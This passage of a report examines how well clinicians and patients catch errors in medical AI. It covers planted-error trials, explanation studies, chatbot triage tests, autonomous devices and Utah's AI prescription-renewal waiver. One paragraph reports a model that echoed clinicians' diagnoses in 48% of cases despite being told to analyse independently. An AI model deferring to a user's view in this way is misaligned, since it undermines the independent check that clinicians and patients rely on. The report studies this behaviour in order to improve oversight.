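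Meeting all four conditions may still not be enough. The physicians in the Pakistani trial were trained in AI, had an average of more than 12 minutes per case and were free to ignore the advice, yet wrong advice still lowered their scores. However, nobody had told them where this particular system tended to fail. The four conditions look necessary, but only measuring how often clinicians catch errors can show that they are sufficient.

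### Can better design raise the catch rate?

**A warning about doubtful outputs** has the most direct evidence. In a randomised trial by Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2026), 72 AI-trained physicians diagnosed six cases with recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained planted errors. One group also saw the model's accuracy on a benchmark, plus a numerical rating and a traffic light for each recommendation. Each rating was the average of judgements from three language models from different families. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports that this group scored 7.6 points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9).

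That is about half the loss in the earlier trial, although the two trials used different models and physicians. The remedy may also work less well outside an experiment. Three independent models can probably detect an error that a researcher has inserted into another model's answer, but they may make the same mistakes as that model does on its own, and the light would then be green despite the error.

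**An automated second reader** catches some types of error better than others. In *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence*, one AI checker flagged 84% of clinical notes with added or altered content but only 9.6% of notes with something missing. It also flagged 8.9% of notes with no error, so for omissions it was barely better than flagging notes at random. A better method, which listed the facts in the consultation and then looked for each one in the note, caught 36.9% of omissions while flagging 6.2% of error-free notes. An automated reader could therefore help most with invented facts and wrong doses, so that the clinician can concentrate on what the note leaves out.

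**An independent first opinion** requires clinicians to commit to an answer before they see the AI's. The results are disappointing. Everett and colleagues found no significant overall difference between clinicians who answered first and those who saw the AI's opinion first. Those who saw the AI's opinion first did 8.9 points better on the final diagnosis and next steps. The trial didn't plant errors, though, so it can't show which order helps clinicians catch more of them. In Chanda and colleagues' study, the physicians all answered first, and they still gave up a correct answer in 17 of the 48 decisions where CORA contradicted it.

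Everett and colleagues also found that the clinician's answer influenced the AI's. When the AI received the clinician's answer first, its list included all three of the clinician's diagnoses in 48% of sampled cases, compared with 3% when it went first. This happened even though the researchers had instructed it to analyse the case independently before considering the clinician's view. A safer design would withhold the clinician's answer until the model had given its own. Even then, forming an independent opinion takes the clinician nearly as long as doing the work without AI, which removes much of the reason for using it.

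**Selective referral** would send reviewers only the cases that the system is unsure about. Roy (2026), in *AI-Instigated Human Oversight*, proposes a system that assesses its own uncertainty and escalates uncertain cases, but hasn't yet tested it on clinical cases. Suppose a system makes 200 errors in 10,000 cases, and a reviewer who checks every case catches 34% of them, or 68. Suppose instead that the reviewer checks only the 1,000 least certain cases, which contain 120 of the errors, and with ten times as long for each case catches 70% of those, or 84. If the system is usually confident when it is wrong, so that the referred cases contain only 40 errors, the same 70% catch rate stops 28. The benefit therefore depends on whether the system's uncertainty predicts its errors, and a developer can measure that before anyone relies on the system.

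A hospital could plant AI outputs that are known to be wrong in a reviewer's normal work, with software that blocks them from reaching patients. Airports already do something similar by inserting fake weapons into the X-ray images that security staff check. Planted errors might keep reviewers alert by making errors less rare, but the effect on clinicians who review AI still needs a trial. They would also let the hospital measure its own catch rate. With 50 planted errors and a true catch rate of one-third, the estimate would be accurate to within about 13 percentage points, enough to distinguish a reviewer who stops most errors from one who mostly just approves outputs.

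## Does user understanding help people catch mistakes?

A hospital that finds a low catch rate may try to raise it by teaching staff more about the tool. But people can understand a tool in different ways. An engineer may know how the program that reads head CT scans turns an image into a probability. A radiographer who has worked with it for a year may have noticed that it misses small bleeds in patients with old strokes. A radiologist may look at tonight's scan and see a bleed that the program missed.

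The radiologist knows that this output is wrong and is the only one of the three who can correct it directly. The radiographer can't see the bleed, but knows when the model tends to fail and can ask for a second opinion whenever the patient has had a stroke. The engineer knows how the model works, but can help only by working out from its design where it will fail, which is very hard for a large neural network.

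### What pilots need to know

Few airline pilots could explain the software that helps them fly, but they must know what it is doing at all times. If they lose track, they reduce the automation step by step or switch it off, and fly manually until they understand the situation again, as Ong, Merle and colleagues explain in *Flight rules for clinical AI* (2026). They also know the system's limits, such as the maximum crosswind in which they may use automatic landing.

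In 2013, the pilots of Asiana Airlines Flight 214 relied on the auto-throttle to control their speed without realising they had set it up wrongly. The aircraft became too slow to stay in the air and crashed in San Francisco. Checking the airspeed would have helped, but knowing how engineers had programmed the auto-throttle probably wouldn't have.

Ong and colleagues want clinicians to have this "operational understanding" of AI. The closest medical parallel is a system that adjusts anaesthetic doses by itself. The anaesthetist knows its operating limits and switches to manual control if the patient's readings drift outside the expected range.

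The pilots' rule is harder to apply to a language model. Ong and colleagues say it is an open question whether developers can make generative AI work within clear limits and signal when it reaches them. A pilot can also check the automation against separate instruments, while someone reading a fluent but false paragraph may never feel confused, and so not think to switch to manual. A patient at home has no manual mode, and the nearest equivalent is to stop relying on the chatbot and call a nurse or doctor.

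Training may help clinicians more than it helps patients. European rules require pilots to spend 48 hours in simulators every three years. Ong and colleagues suggest similar simulations for clinicians, in which an AI tool fails and they practise deciding when to override it. This would teach them when the tool tends to fail without requiring them to learn how a neural network works.

### Image explanations and a biased model

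Developers usually try to help users judge an output by adding an explanation. The best-known test of this is Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues' *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (*JAMA*, 2023). They gave 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants descriptions of real patients with acute respiratory failure. An AI model assessed whether each patient had pneumonia, heart failure or chronic lung disease. According to The Hospitalist, 226 of the clinicians also saw explanations and 231 didn't. The explanations were heatmaps highlighting the parts of the chest X-ray that most influenced the model.

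Some of the models were deliberately biased. One gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Its heatmap highlighted signs of low bone density, which has nothing to do with pneumonia but is common in old age. A clinician who understood the heatmap could have seen that the model was relying on irrelevant features.

Malcom and Smith's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* reports that clinicians were right about 73% of the time without AI. The ordinary model raised accuracy by 2.9 percentage points without heatmaps and 4.4 points with them. The biased model lowered it by 11.3 points, and heatmaps didn't help clinicians recover the lost accuracy.

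Jabbour's reasoning is that a clinician has to understand both the AI's explanation and what it is meant to convey. A clinician who already suspected that the model was guessing from the patient's age might recognize this from a bright patch over a bone in the heatmap, but one who didn't could easily take the patch for a sign of disease.

Other studies of image explanations have also found little benefit. A 2026 review, *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy rose from 82.5% to 87.7% when they saw the AI's prediction. Adding an explanation raised it to 88.5%, but this further gain wasn't statistically significant.

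Favourable results don't always show that explanations help people catch errors. Some studies in the review measured trust and satisfaction, which can rise even if users catch fewer mistakes. *Explainable AI decision support improves accuracy during telehealth strep throat screening* measured accuracy, but used only cases in which the AI's advice was correct, so an explanation that persuaded people to accept all of the AI's advice would have produced a perfect score.

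### Written reasons from language models

Language models can produce written explanations, which should be easier to check than a heatmap. Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested this in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases, each with a short history and at least one CT or MRI image. One group had no AI, and the others received GPT-4's advice in different formats.

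| What GPT-4 provided | GPT-4's accuracy | Radiologists' gain over no AI | Followed a correct diagnosis | Followed a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| One diagnosis with little or no explanation | 75% | 5.0 points (not significant) | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses with short justifications | 65% for the first choice | 2.5 points (not significant) | 75–88% | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasons | 80% | 12.2 points | 91–94% | 30% |

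The ranges in the last two columns depend on whether the explanation itself was sound. For the list of five, they show how often radiologists followed the first choice.

Radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons did best, scoring 7.2 points higher than those who saw only a diagnosis. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that reasons help physicians identify and correct the model's errors. But the last column shows that radiologists followed wrong advice about as often with reasons as with a bare diagnosis. These rates are imprecise because GPT-4 got only four cases wrong when it gave reasons and five when it gave a bare diagnosis.

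The gain probably has other causes. GPT-4 was right more often when it wrote out its reasons step by step, so the radiologists who saw those reasons received better advice. They also accepted more of its correct diagnoses. They still did better in an analysis that adjusted for whether GPT-4 was right. But there was no significant gain on the cases where all three formats were equally right or equally wrong. Leaving out the other cases did make a difference harder to detect.

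The radiologists may not have checked the reasons closely. When GPT-4's diagnosis was correct, they accepted it 90.8% of the time if the reasons were sound and 94.0% of the time if the reasons were flawed. If they had checked each step, flawed reasons should have made them more doubtful.

Doctors were worst at catching errors when shown the list of five diagnoses, even though they routinely make such lists themselves. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a long list looks complete, so doctors stop considering what it leaves out. Adding alternatives could therefore discourage independent thought, even when the designer means to encourage it.

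In the two formats with a single diagnosis, radiologists rejected about 70% of GPT-4's wrong answers, roughly twice the catch rate in most of the planted-error experiments. They could see the images and had to write their own diagnosis. When they rejected a wrong answer, they didn't always find the right one. GPT-4 alone still outperformed every group of radiologists, and newer models may write more persuasive reasons for their errors.

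### The dispute over explainability

Critics of explainability say that today's explanations can't justify an individual decision. A language model's stated reasons may not describe how it reached its answer, and Spitzer and colleagues acknowledge that such unfaithful explanations are of little help in checking a model. Ong and colleagues warn that a model's justifications may not reflect valid reasoning. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* cites research in which making models more explainable didn't stop people from relying on wrong advice, and sometimes made them worse at detecting it.

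Critics therefore put more weight on validation, which means testing a tool on many patients and counting its errors. A record of being right for 980 of 1,000 similar patients is better evidence that the tool will be right for the next one than a plausible explanation of its answer. But validation can miss a flaw that the test data share with the training data.

*Defending explicability as a principle for the ethics of artificial intelligence* gives the example of a model that predicts which patients with pneumonia are likely to die, so that a hospital can decide whom to admit. The model has learned that patients with asthma are at lower risk. They died less often in its training data, but only because doctors had sent them to intensive care for aggressive treatment. If a hospital relied on the model and sent these patients home, they would lose the treatment that had kept them alive.

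This model would probably have looked good if tested on more records from the same hospitals, because asthma patients in those records did survive more often. But a doctor who read that asthma lowered the predicted risk would see immediately that something was wrong. This is a strong argument for explanations, because they could reveal a fatal flaw that a large accuracy test would miss.

*Should AI models be explainable to clinicians?* describes a model that predicted deaths in intensive care partly from visits by a priest. The prediction may work as long as priests visit dying patients, but if the hospital changed its visiting policy, the model could become less accurate even though the patients' health hadn't changed.

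Both examples concern a flaw in the whole model. Before release, someone can study what drives the predictions across thousands of patients, find the flaw once, and fix it for everyone. In the *JAMA* experiment, clinicians had to find a similar flaw from individual heatmaps while diagnosing patients, and the heatmaps didn't protect them. Explanations are therefore easier to justify for system-level oversight than for case-by-case review.

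Defenders also argue that people need to know the reasons for a decision to contest it. For example, a patient sent home because of a low risk score can object if they know that their asthma lowered the score. This works only if the stated reason is the real one. A list of the factors in a simple risk score can meet that condition, but a language model's account of its own thinking may not.

### The FDA's independent-review test

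The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 created the exemption from device regulation for decision-support software that a professional can independently check. *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) is the FDA's current guidance on the exemption. The agency issued it on 6 January and replaced that version on 29 January.

The software must meet four criteria. It can't analyse medical images, so the CT program doesn't qualify however well it explains its score. It must work with medical information, and it must support a health professional's decisions. The fourth criterion, according to the law firm Hooper Lundy, is that the developer must intend the professional to be able to "independently review the basis" for a recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on it.

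According to Frier Levitt, the FDA recommends that developers state the intended use, the patient population and the inputs the software needs, and describe in plain language how they developed and validated the algorithm. Katten's *FDA Clinical Decision Support Software Guidance Refresh* adds that the software should show relevant information about the individual patient, including what is unknown. For example, if a dosing tool shows that it has no recent kidney test, a doctor can order one before accepting the dose.

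Knowing the patient population and validation results helps a professional judge when the software may fail, and knowing the patient's details helps them judge the output for that patient. They can use both kinds of information without understanding how the model works internally.

Under the 2026 guidance, the FDA also considers urgent decisions as part of independent review, instead of under the third criterion, which concerns support for professionals' decisions. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the practical approach remains the same and that the FDA still hasn't explained which decisions count as time-critical. According to National Law Review, the agency will also consider how automated the software is. Putting urgency under independent review makes sense because professionals need time to check the software's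 recommendations.

In another change, the FDA won't enforce device requirements just because software gives a single recommendation, if only one option is clinically appropriate. Its 2022 guidance was stricter, partly because of concerns about automation bias. The radiologists followed wrong advice more often when they saw five options than when they saw one, which suggests that this change may do little harm.

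The test has two important gaps. A developer can meet it without measuring how many wrong recommendations professionals catch, and the exemption covers only software for professionals. Covington notes that the guidance doesn't address tools for patients.

### Members of the public with a chatbot

The largest experiment on this problem is reported in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026). A team led by the University of Oxford gave 1,298 UK adults up to two of ten medical scenarios each. Participants imagined having the symptoms at home. They chose among five responses, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance, and named conditions that might explain the symptoms.

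Three doctors had agreed on the right response to each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. Participants in three groups used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would at home, mostly a search engine or a trusted website such as the NHS's.

When the researchers gave the models the full scenario, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases on average and chose the right response in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in at most 34.5% of cases and chose the right response in at most 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing a response, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times as high as theirs.

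The transcripts show that information was lost at two points:

| Stage | Share that included a relevant condition |
|---|---:|
| The model's answer when it had the full scenario | 94.9% on average |
| The model's replies during a conversation with a participant | 66–73%, depending on the model |
| The participant's final answer | at most 34.5% |

Bean and colleagues closely read 30 conversations between users and the model and found that 16 began with only part of the relevant information. In seven of those, the user mentioned more symptoms later. Doctors ask questions partly because patients often don't know which symptoms matter.

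The models also made mistakes. Two participants described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a type of bleed around the brain, in very similar words. A model told one to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room. Each participant saw only one of these replies, so neither could notice the inconsistency.

Participants left some of the models' good suggestions out of their final answers. The models suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which 34.0% were correct. Participants listed an average of 1.33 conditions in their final answers, of which 38.7% were correct. Choosing at random from the models' suggestions would have given about 34%, so participants could barely tell the good suggestions from the bad ones.

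A few participants steered the conversation away from a model's mistake, and one held back some information to test the model's suggestions later. Others relied on how the model sounded, including one who said that "the AI seemed pretty confident".

The experiment ran from August to October 2024, and the models it tested are now old. Newer models are more accurate and may ask better questions, which could reduce the first loss. The second loss may be harder to fix because it depends on what people do with good advice. Participants also weren't ill. Real symptoms might lead people to describe their condition more fully, or make them too frightened to think clearly.

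### Accepting wrong advice and ignoring right advice

Other studies help explain why users choose badly. In *People over trust AI-generated medical responses* (2024), people rated low-accuracy AI answers about as trustworthy as doctors' answers. In *But it sounded confident* (2026), Denecke and Gabarron showed 115 people 15 pieces of chatbot advice, three on each of five common health problems. Across all ratings, participants rejected 58% of the inaccurate advice as inaccurate, but also 14% of the accurate advice. They did worse on some potentially dangerous problems, with only 41.7% rejecting the inaccurate advice about chest pain.

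These rates may be higher than they would be in ordinary use, because the survey asked people directly whether each piece of advice was accurate. Denecke and Gabarron also decided which advice was accurate without having a clinician check. Still, people who felt confident about understanding health information didn't trust the advice significantly more or less than others. Disclaimers had mixed effects on whether people would seek a second opinion, so adding one is a weak substitute for making the advice more accurate.

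Users can also lose out by ignoring good advice. In a randomised trial, *Technology-supported self-triage decision making*, people decided how urgently a case needed care, then consulted either ChatGPT or Ada, a symptom-assessment app. Ada raised its users' accuracy from 53.2% to 64.5%, while ChatGPT made almost no difference.

When people started with the right answer and Ada gave them the wrong one, they kept the right answer in 21 of 29 cases. When they started with the wrong answer and Ada gave them the right one, they switched in only 63 of 170 cases. So bad advice misled 8 people, while 107 didn't benefit from good advice. Many of those 107 probably planned to see a doctor unnecessarily, which is usually less dangerous than missing an emergency. But a tool that is usually right can help users much less if they can't tell when to believe it.

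### Chatbots that judge urgency

In January 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Health, a consumer tool that can suggest how urgently someone should see a clinician. Ramaswamy, Tyagi and colleagues (2026) tested it in *ChatGPT Health performance in a structured test of triage recommendations*. They wrote 60 cases and varied details such as the patient's race and sex, producing 960 responses. In 33 of 64 responses to emergencies (51.6%), the tool recommended seeing a doctor within 24 to 48 hours instead of going to an emergency department.

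That figure comes from only two conditions, each presented with and without test results. Worsening asthma accounted for 28 of the 33 errors. The other condition was diabetic ketoacidosis, in which a lack of insulin makes the blood dangerously acidic. In a separate test with strokes, severe allergic reactions and other textbook emergencies, the tool made no such errors in 128 responses.

ChatGPT Health's explanations could have helped a doctor spot the asthma error. In one reply, it noted that the patient's carbon dioxide was slightly raised, an early sign of poor breathing, but concluded that this didn't prove immediate respiratory failure. A doctor might recognise the danger from the raised carbon dioxide, but a patient could easily be reassured by the conclusion.

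In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure*, Fraile Navarro, Sheng and colleagues (2026) argue that much of the 51.6% came from the test's format, which made the chatbot choose one of four letters and didn't let it ask questions. They ran the same four emergency cases on six other models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, but didn't test ChatGPT Health itself.

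With the original prompts, the six models recommended care that was too slow in 17% of responses. When the researchers rewrote the cases in a patient's own words and let the models answer freely, the figure rose to 50%. It was 21% when the models had to answer the same rewritten cases by choosing a letter. All the errors in the free-text answers were recommendations to see someone the same day, which the scoring system counted as "within 24 to 48 hours".

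Most of the free-text answers were conditional. For example, a model might tell someone with diabetes to check their ketones, and to go to an emergency department if the level was high or they couldn't check it. Fraile Navarro and colleagues point out that a real patient could reply with the result and get updated advice. A clinician who reviewed a sample rated 20 of 23 responses safe.

This is a fair criticism of the 51.6% figure, but conditional advice also depends heavily on the user, who needs to take the measurement, read it correctly and act on it. A test that supplies the patient's replies in advance, as Fraile Navarro and colleagues propose, would show whether the model gives the right advice once it has the facts, but not whether a frightened person would provide those facts.

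Results also vary with the cases and models. In *Evaluating the accuracy of ChatGPT model versions for giving care-seeking advice*, Kopka, He and Feufel (2026) tested 22 ChatGPT models on 45 cases. The best, o1-mini, was right 74% of the time, and newer models weren't better overall. But in *Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence for Patient Self-Triage*, ChatGPT and Gemini referred all five emergencies to hospital, while the NHS's online symptom checker referred one of them to a nurse by phone. Five cases are too few to show that the chatbots were safer.

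### Which understanding protects patients

Being able to judge a particular output protects most directly against mistakes. This ability seems to come mainly from knowing the subject and having separate evidence about the patient. Very experienced radiologists caught more than twice as many wrong mammogram ratings as inexperienced radiologists did. In the dermatology study, physicians never found the right answer when both they and the AI were wrong at first. But people who can judge an output well often have the least need for the tool.

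Knowing when a tool fails is more practical for everyone else. A patient can't easily learn to assess respiratory failure, but could follow a rule not to use a chatbot for asthma that a reliever inhaler isn't controlling. Clinicians who knew that a model overestimated pneumonia in people over 80 could ignore its score for those patients. Direct evidence that such warnings work is limited. The closest evidence comes from the trial in which accuracy information and traffic-light ratings raised physicians' scores by 7.6 points.

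Such warnings also work only if failures follow a pattern. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that ChatGPT Health showed a crisis-line banner in all 16 responses to one patient with suicidal thoughts, but in none of 16 when the same description included normal test results. Users couldn't reasonably learn to expect that, so a developer has to fix the fault or prevent the tool from handling those cases alone.

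There is little evidence that knowing how a model works is enough to protect patients. In the Pakistani trial, physicians with general training in AI still scored lower when the AI's advice was wrong. Developers and auditors need to know how a model works to find and fix its flaws, but a hospital with limited training time would probably do better to teach clinicians where its own tools fail.

### When poor understanding is dangerous by itself

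If a tool collects its own data and something else reliably checks its output, poor user understanding may add little risk. An untrained bystander can use an automated defibrillator because the device reads the heart rhythm itself and controls whether it can deliver a shock. A patient doesn't need to recognise a wrong potassium result if the laboratory repeats every abnormal test before reporting it. In these cases, poor understanding is dangerous mainly when the other checks fail.

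Chatbots are different because the user supplies the information and often has to act on the answer. A user who doesn't know that a symptom matters may leave it out, which makes a wrong answer more likely. In the earlier formula for serious harms, user understanding affected only the share of errors nobody caught, but for a chatbot it can also affect the error rate.

Having a clinician review the chatbot's replies would not necessarily solve this. If the patient never mentioned their stiff neck, the clinician wouldn't know about it unless they asked. The patient might also ignore a correct reply. In the Oxford experiment, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, but at most 34.5% of participants' final answers included one. If a reviewer had made sure that every conversation mentioned a relevant condition, and the ratio between those two figures had stayed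 the same, about half of the final answers would still not have included one.

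## What has happened where health AI acts without case-by-case approval

The automated external defibrillator (AED) would rank among the most dangerous devices in medicine if judged only by its autonomy, the consequences of its decisions and how well its users understand it. When someone collapses in an airport, a bystander sticks two pads to their chest, and the device decides whether to allow a shock. The bystander can't read a heart rhythm, and the patient may die if the device gets it wrong. On most models the bystander presses a button to deliver the shock, but this only gives them a moment to check that nobody is touching the patient.

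### Defibrillators and insulin pumps

AEDs nevertheless save lives. In a 2004 trial by Hallstrom and colleagues, volunteers at places such as shopping centres and apartment blocks learned cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), and randomly selected sites also had AEDs. At sites with AEDs, 30 of 128 people survived a cardiac arrest, compared with 15 of 107 at the others. Those volunteers had training, but in a 1999 simulation by Gundry and colleagues, untrained children of 11 or 12 took an average of 90 seconds to deliver a shock, while professionals took 67.

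The device only has to decide whether the heart is in one of a few rhythms that a shock can correct. It measures the heart's electrical activity itself, so its decision doesn't depend on how the bystander describes the patient. Developers can test it on recorded rhythms that experts have labelled. The American Heart Association recommended in 1997 that an AED should withhold a shock for more than 99% of normal rhythms and recognise more than 90% of cases of ventricular fibrillation, the main rhythm that needs one. If the device finds no rhythm that a shock can correct, it withholds the shock and the bystander continues CPR.

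That default is safe only compared with having no device. A patient whose fibrillation the device misses may die, but would have been no better off without it. The AED ranks so badly on the three factors because they leave out both this comparison and the error rate.

Automated insulin delivery is a harder test because its users aren't already dying, and too much insulin can kill within hours. A sensor under the skin measures glucose every few minutes, and an algorithm adjusts the pump's dose without anyone approving each change, though most systems still need the user to enter meals. If the pump loses the sensor's signal, it returns to a preset rate. In a six-month trial of 168 people with type 1 diabetes, the share of time spent in the target glucose range rose from 61% to 71% among users of an automated system and stayed at 59% in the control group (Brown et al., 2019). Nobody in either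 group had severe low blood sugar, but one person using the automated system developed diabetic ketoacidosis.

Some of the worst failures have come from the equipment around the algorithm. In 2024, a fault in Tandem's phone app drained the batteries of the company's insulin pumps, and Tandem received 224 reports of injuries. In November 2025, Abbott warned that some of its glucose sensors were giving falsely low readings, which it linked to 736 serious adverse events and seven deaths worldwide. Taking readings directly from a sensor avoids users' input mistakes, but a falsely low reading will still make a pump deliver too little insulin, and someone who acts on it may take too little.

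Neither device uses a language model, which limits the comparison. A developer can collect thousands of recorded heart rhythms but can't list every way a patient might describe feeling dizzy. The design principles still apply to chatbots. A developer can restrict a chatbot to a few decisions, take data from a sensor or laboratory where possible, and choose what happens when the program's result is uncertain. That last choice is harder in prescribing because withholding apixaban may cause a stroke. A short emergency supply and a call from a physician may be safer than a refusal or a 90-day renewal.

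### Eye screening

Diabetes can damage the retina for years before a patient notices, and many people with diabetes miss their eye examinations. In 2018, the FDA authorised IDx-DR, now called LumineticsCore, which diagnoses this damage without a clinician interpreting the images. Staff at a primary care clinic photograph the patient's retinas, and the program recommends either a visit to a specialist or another test in 12 months.

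In the pivotal trial, Abràmoff and colleagues (2018) tested the system on 900 patients at 10 primary care sites. It detected 87.2% of patients with more than mild disease and correctly cleared 90.7% of the others. Missing about one in eight of the patients with more than mild disease is easier to accept here than it would be in a program that looks for bleeding in the brain, because this disease usually progresses slowly and the next annual test offers another chance to find it. However, the program may miss the disease again for the same reason it did the first time.

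Later results depend heavily on the product. Lee and colleagues (2021) ran seven systems on images from almost 24,000 US veterans and found that sensitivity ranged from 51% to 86%. Brant and colleagues (2025) had specialists regrade images from 4,537 patients at 45 sites in India that were already using Google's system. The system had detected 97.0% of the most severe cases, with a specificity of 96.4%. These differences are a good reason to approve individual products rather than "AI eye screening" in general.

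Correctly detecting a problem helps only if the patient then sees a specialist. Wolf and colleagues (2024) randomly assigned 164 young people with diabetes to either a referral to an eye doctor or an autonomous AI eye examination at their diabetes clinic, which didn't need a clinician to approve its result. Everyone in the AI group completed an examination within six months, compared with 22% of the referral group. But only 64% of the patients with an abnormal AI result then saw an eye doctor.

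### Normal chest X-rays

ChestLink, a program by the Lithuanian company Oxipit, received European certification in 2022 to report some chest X-rays without a radiologist. It reports only the X-rays it classifies as normal with high confidence and sends the rest to a radiologist.

Plesner and colleagues (2023) ran the program on old X-rays from 1,529 patients at four Danish hospitals. It held back 1,090 of the 1,100 abnormal X-rays for a radiologist, including 616 of the 617 with critical findings. In their original reports, radiologists had identified 72.3% of the abnormal X-rays and 93.5% of the critical ones.

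Despite those figures, 10 of the 130 X-rays that the program would have reported as normal by itself were abnormal, or about 1 in 13, though only one of the 10 was critical. The proportion would probably be lower in a clinic where most people's X-rays are normal. The program would also have saved little work, since the 120 normal X-rays it cleared correctly were 7.8% of the total.

A developer can set a program to clear more X-rays, but it will then miss more abnormal ones. In a second study, Plesner and colleagues (2024) set another commercial program to miss the same share of abnormal X-rays as the radiologists' reports did. The program missed critical findings in 2.2% of abnormal X-rays, compared with 1.1% for the radiologists, so two readers with the same miss rate can pose different risks. Both studies used old images, so the programs didn't affect any patient's care, and the studies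 don't show what happens after an autonomous report.

### Utah's waiver

A panel of radiologists can look at a chest X-ray again and agree on what it shows. Prescription renewals are harder to check, because the right decision may depend on a blood test that nobody ordered.

State and federal law let only licensed professionals prescribe. Under Doctronic's agreement with the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, the state's licensing division will not act against the company for letting its program authorise prescription renewals. Nor will it act against a clinician merely for being the named prescriber on a renewal when they rely on the program and have no direct contact with the patient. This waiver lasts 12 months, and the state can extend it once by up to 12 more.

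The agreement leaves injured patients free to seek compensation. However, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026), Doctronic's terms of service stated that the company "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice" and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the malpractice clause and lifting the cap for renewal decisions. Michelle Mello of Stanford has argued that the contract is unclear about Doctronic's accountability for injuries, according to TechTarget's *Physicians mostly agreed with AI in Utah's AI prescribing pilot*.

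Utah can't waive federal law, but the FDA has signalled that it doesn't plan to intervene, according to the Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026). Doctronic's executives regard the program as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate. ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026) reports that some experts think the program falls under the FDA's authority, and that the executives wouldn't say whether they had asked the agency for permission. The FDA's inaction is somewhat at odds with its August discussion paper, which listed prescribing among the actions that a medical device might take.

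### Which drugs are in and out

The list of about 190 medicines covers long-term conditions such as high blood pressure, diabetes, asthma and depression. It leaves out controlled substances, injectables, short courses of antibiotics and, according to the memorandum, drugs that need routine laboratory monitoring.

That last exclusion is looser than it sounds. The list includes levothyroxine, a thyroid hormone whose dose doctors normally set by blood test. It also includes metformin and several statins, and the memorandum itself describes kidney tests as relevant to metformin and liver tests as relevant to statins. After members of the state's pharmacy and medical boards raised concerns, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed new safeguards in May:

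| Medicine | Proposed safeguard |
|---|---|
| Flecainide and similar drugs for abnormal heart rhythms | Remove from the list |
| Apixaban, rivaroxaban and clopidogrel, which reduce clotting | Ask about bleeding, signs of a brain bleed, new interacting drugs and invasive procedures before each renewal, and send any "yes" to a physician. Limit the first renewal to 30 days. Require current laboratory results, a physician visit at about day 90 and a physician's review twice a year after that |
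| Steroids such as prednisone | Never renew short tapering courses autonomously. For long-term prednisone, require a physician visit at day 60 and then every quarter |
| Chlorthalidone, a diuretic | Require a blood test within 30 days of the first renewal and a physician visit at day 90 |

This is the three-factor argument in practice, since the program stays the same and the checks increase with the harm a mistake could do. But a patient who doesn't know that black, tarry stools can mean internal bleeding may still answer "no" to the bleeding questions unless the program describes the symptom plainly.

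### Missing health records

Doctronic's program checks Surescripts, a network that records which prescriptions pharmacies have filled. These records can show that a doctor has changed a dose, but not that the patient's kidneys are failing or that a hospital doctor told them to stop the drug last week. The state recommended encouraging patients to either give access to their health record or accept a free telehealth visit, and recording why if they refused. It also considered requiring one of the two, or changing nothing.

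The office mainly argued that ordinary renewals often involve little information too. A covering doctor may approve a queue of requests without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah pharmacists can already give an emergency refill of up to 30 days or the quantity last dispensed. A strict requirement could also exclude people without a regular doctor, about 22% of Utah adults by one estimate. These are fair points against comparing the program with an ideal physician. However, the office conceded that a patient's history matters most for long-term conditions, and that pharmacists and emergency doctors have other information, such as what they learn from talking with the patient in person.

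Its recommendation also relied partly on physicians reviewing every renewal during the first phase. That protection will end with that phase, so the case for requiring records will be stronger than it was in May.

### The medical board's call for suspension

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the agreement only after the service was live. In a letter dated 20 April, it recommended suspending the program immediately. The board argued that each renewal is a chance to adjust the dose, look for side effects and check that the drug still works. Without that review, it said, patients could stay on outdated treatment for years.

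The state refused the next day. The Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns with Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation* (2026) said that several medical professionals had reviewed the pilot before launch and that physicians were still approving every renewal. It also objected that the board had written the letter outside a public meeting. Eleven of the 14 members had signed the letter, and those present at a public meeting in May voted unanimously to ratify it, according to the board's minutes (Utah Medical Board, 2026).

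Both sides have a point, since the board described what a renewal should involve and the state described what often happens. The program removes a useful check for patients whose usual doctor would have examined them, but it may remove very little for those who have no doctor or whose doctor would have approved the renewal without looking. Nobody has reported how many Doctronic users fall into each group.

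The Utah Medical Board and the state later set up a joint working group. At the board's June meeting, the Federation of State Medical Boards said that its guidance covers AI that assists a clinician and that it had written none for autonomous use.

### When prior review ends

Physicians must approve renewals for the first 250 patients in advance. The Utah Department of Commerce told the board that Doctronic must also demonstrate "consistent safety" before that phase can end. The agreement names three measures for the first phase but doesn't set a pass mark for any of them: how many requests the program approves, how often physicians agree with it, and how often the prescription reaches the pharmacy.

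This makes the decision hard to predict or challenge. Doctronic has published agreement rates of 91% and 97%, depending on how agreement is counted. If the two pilots count agreement similarly, both rates are below the 98% threshold Utah set for Legion.

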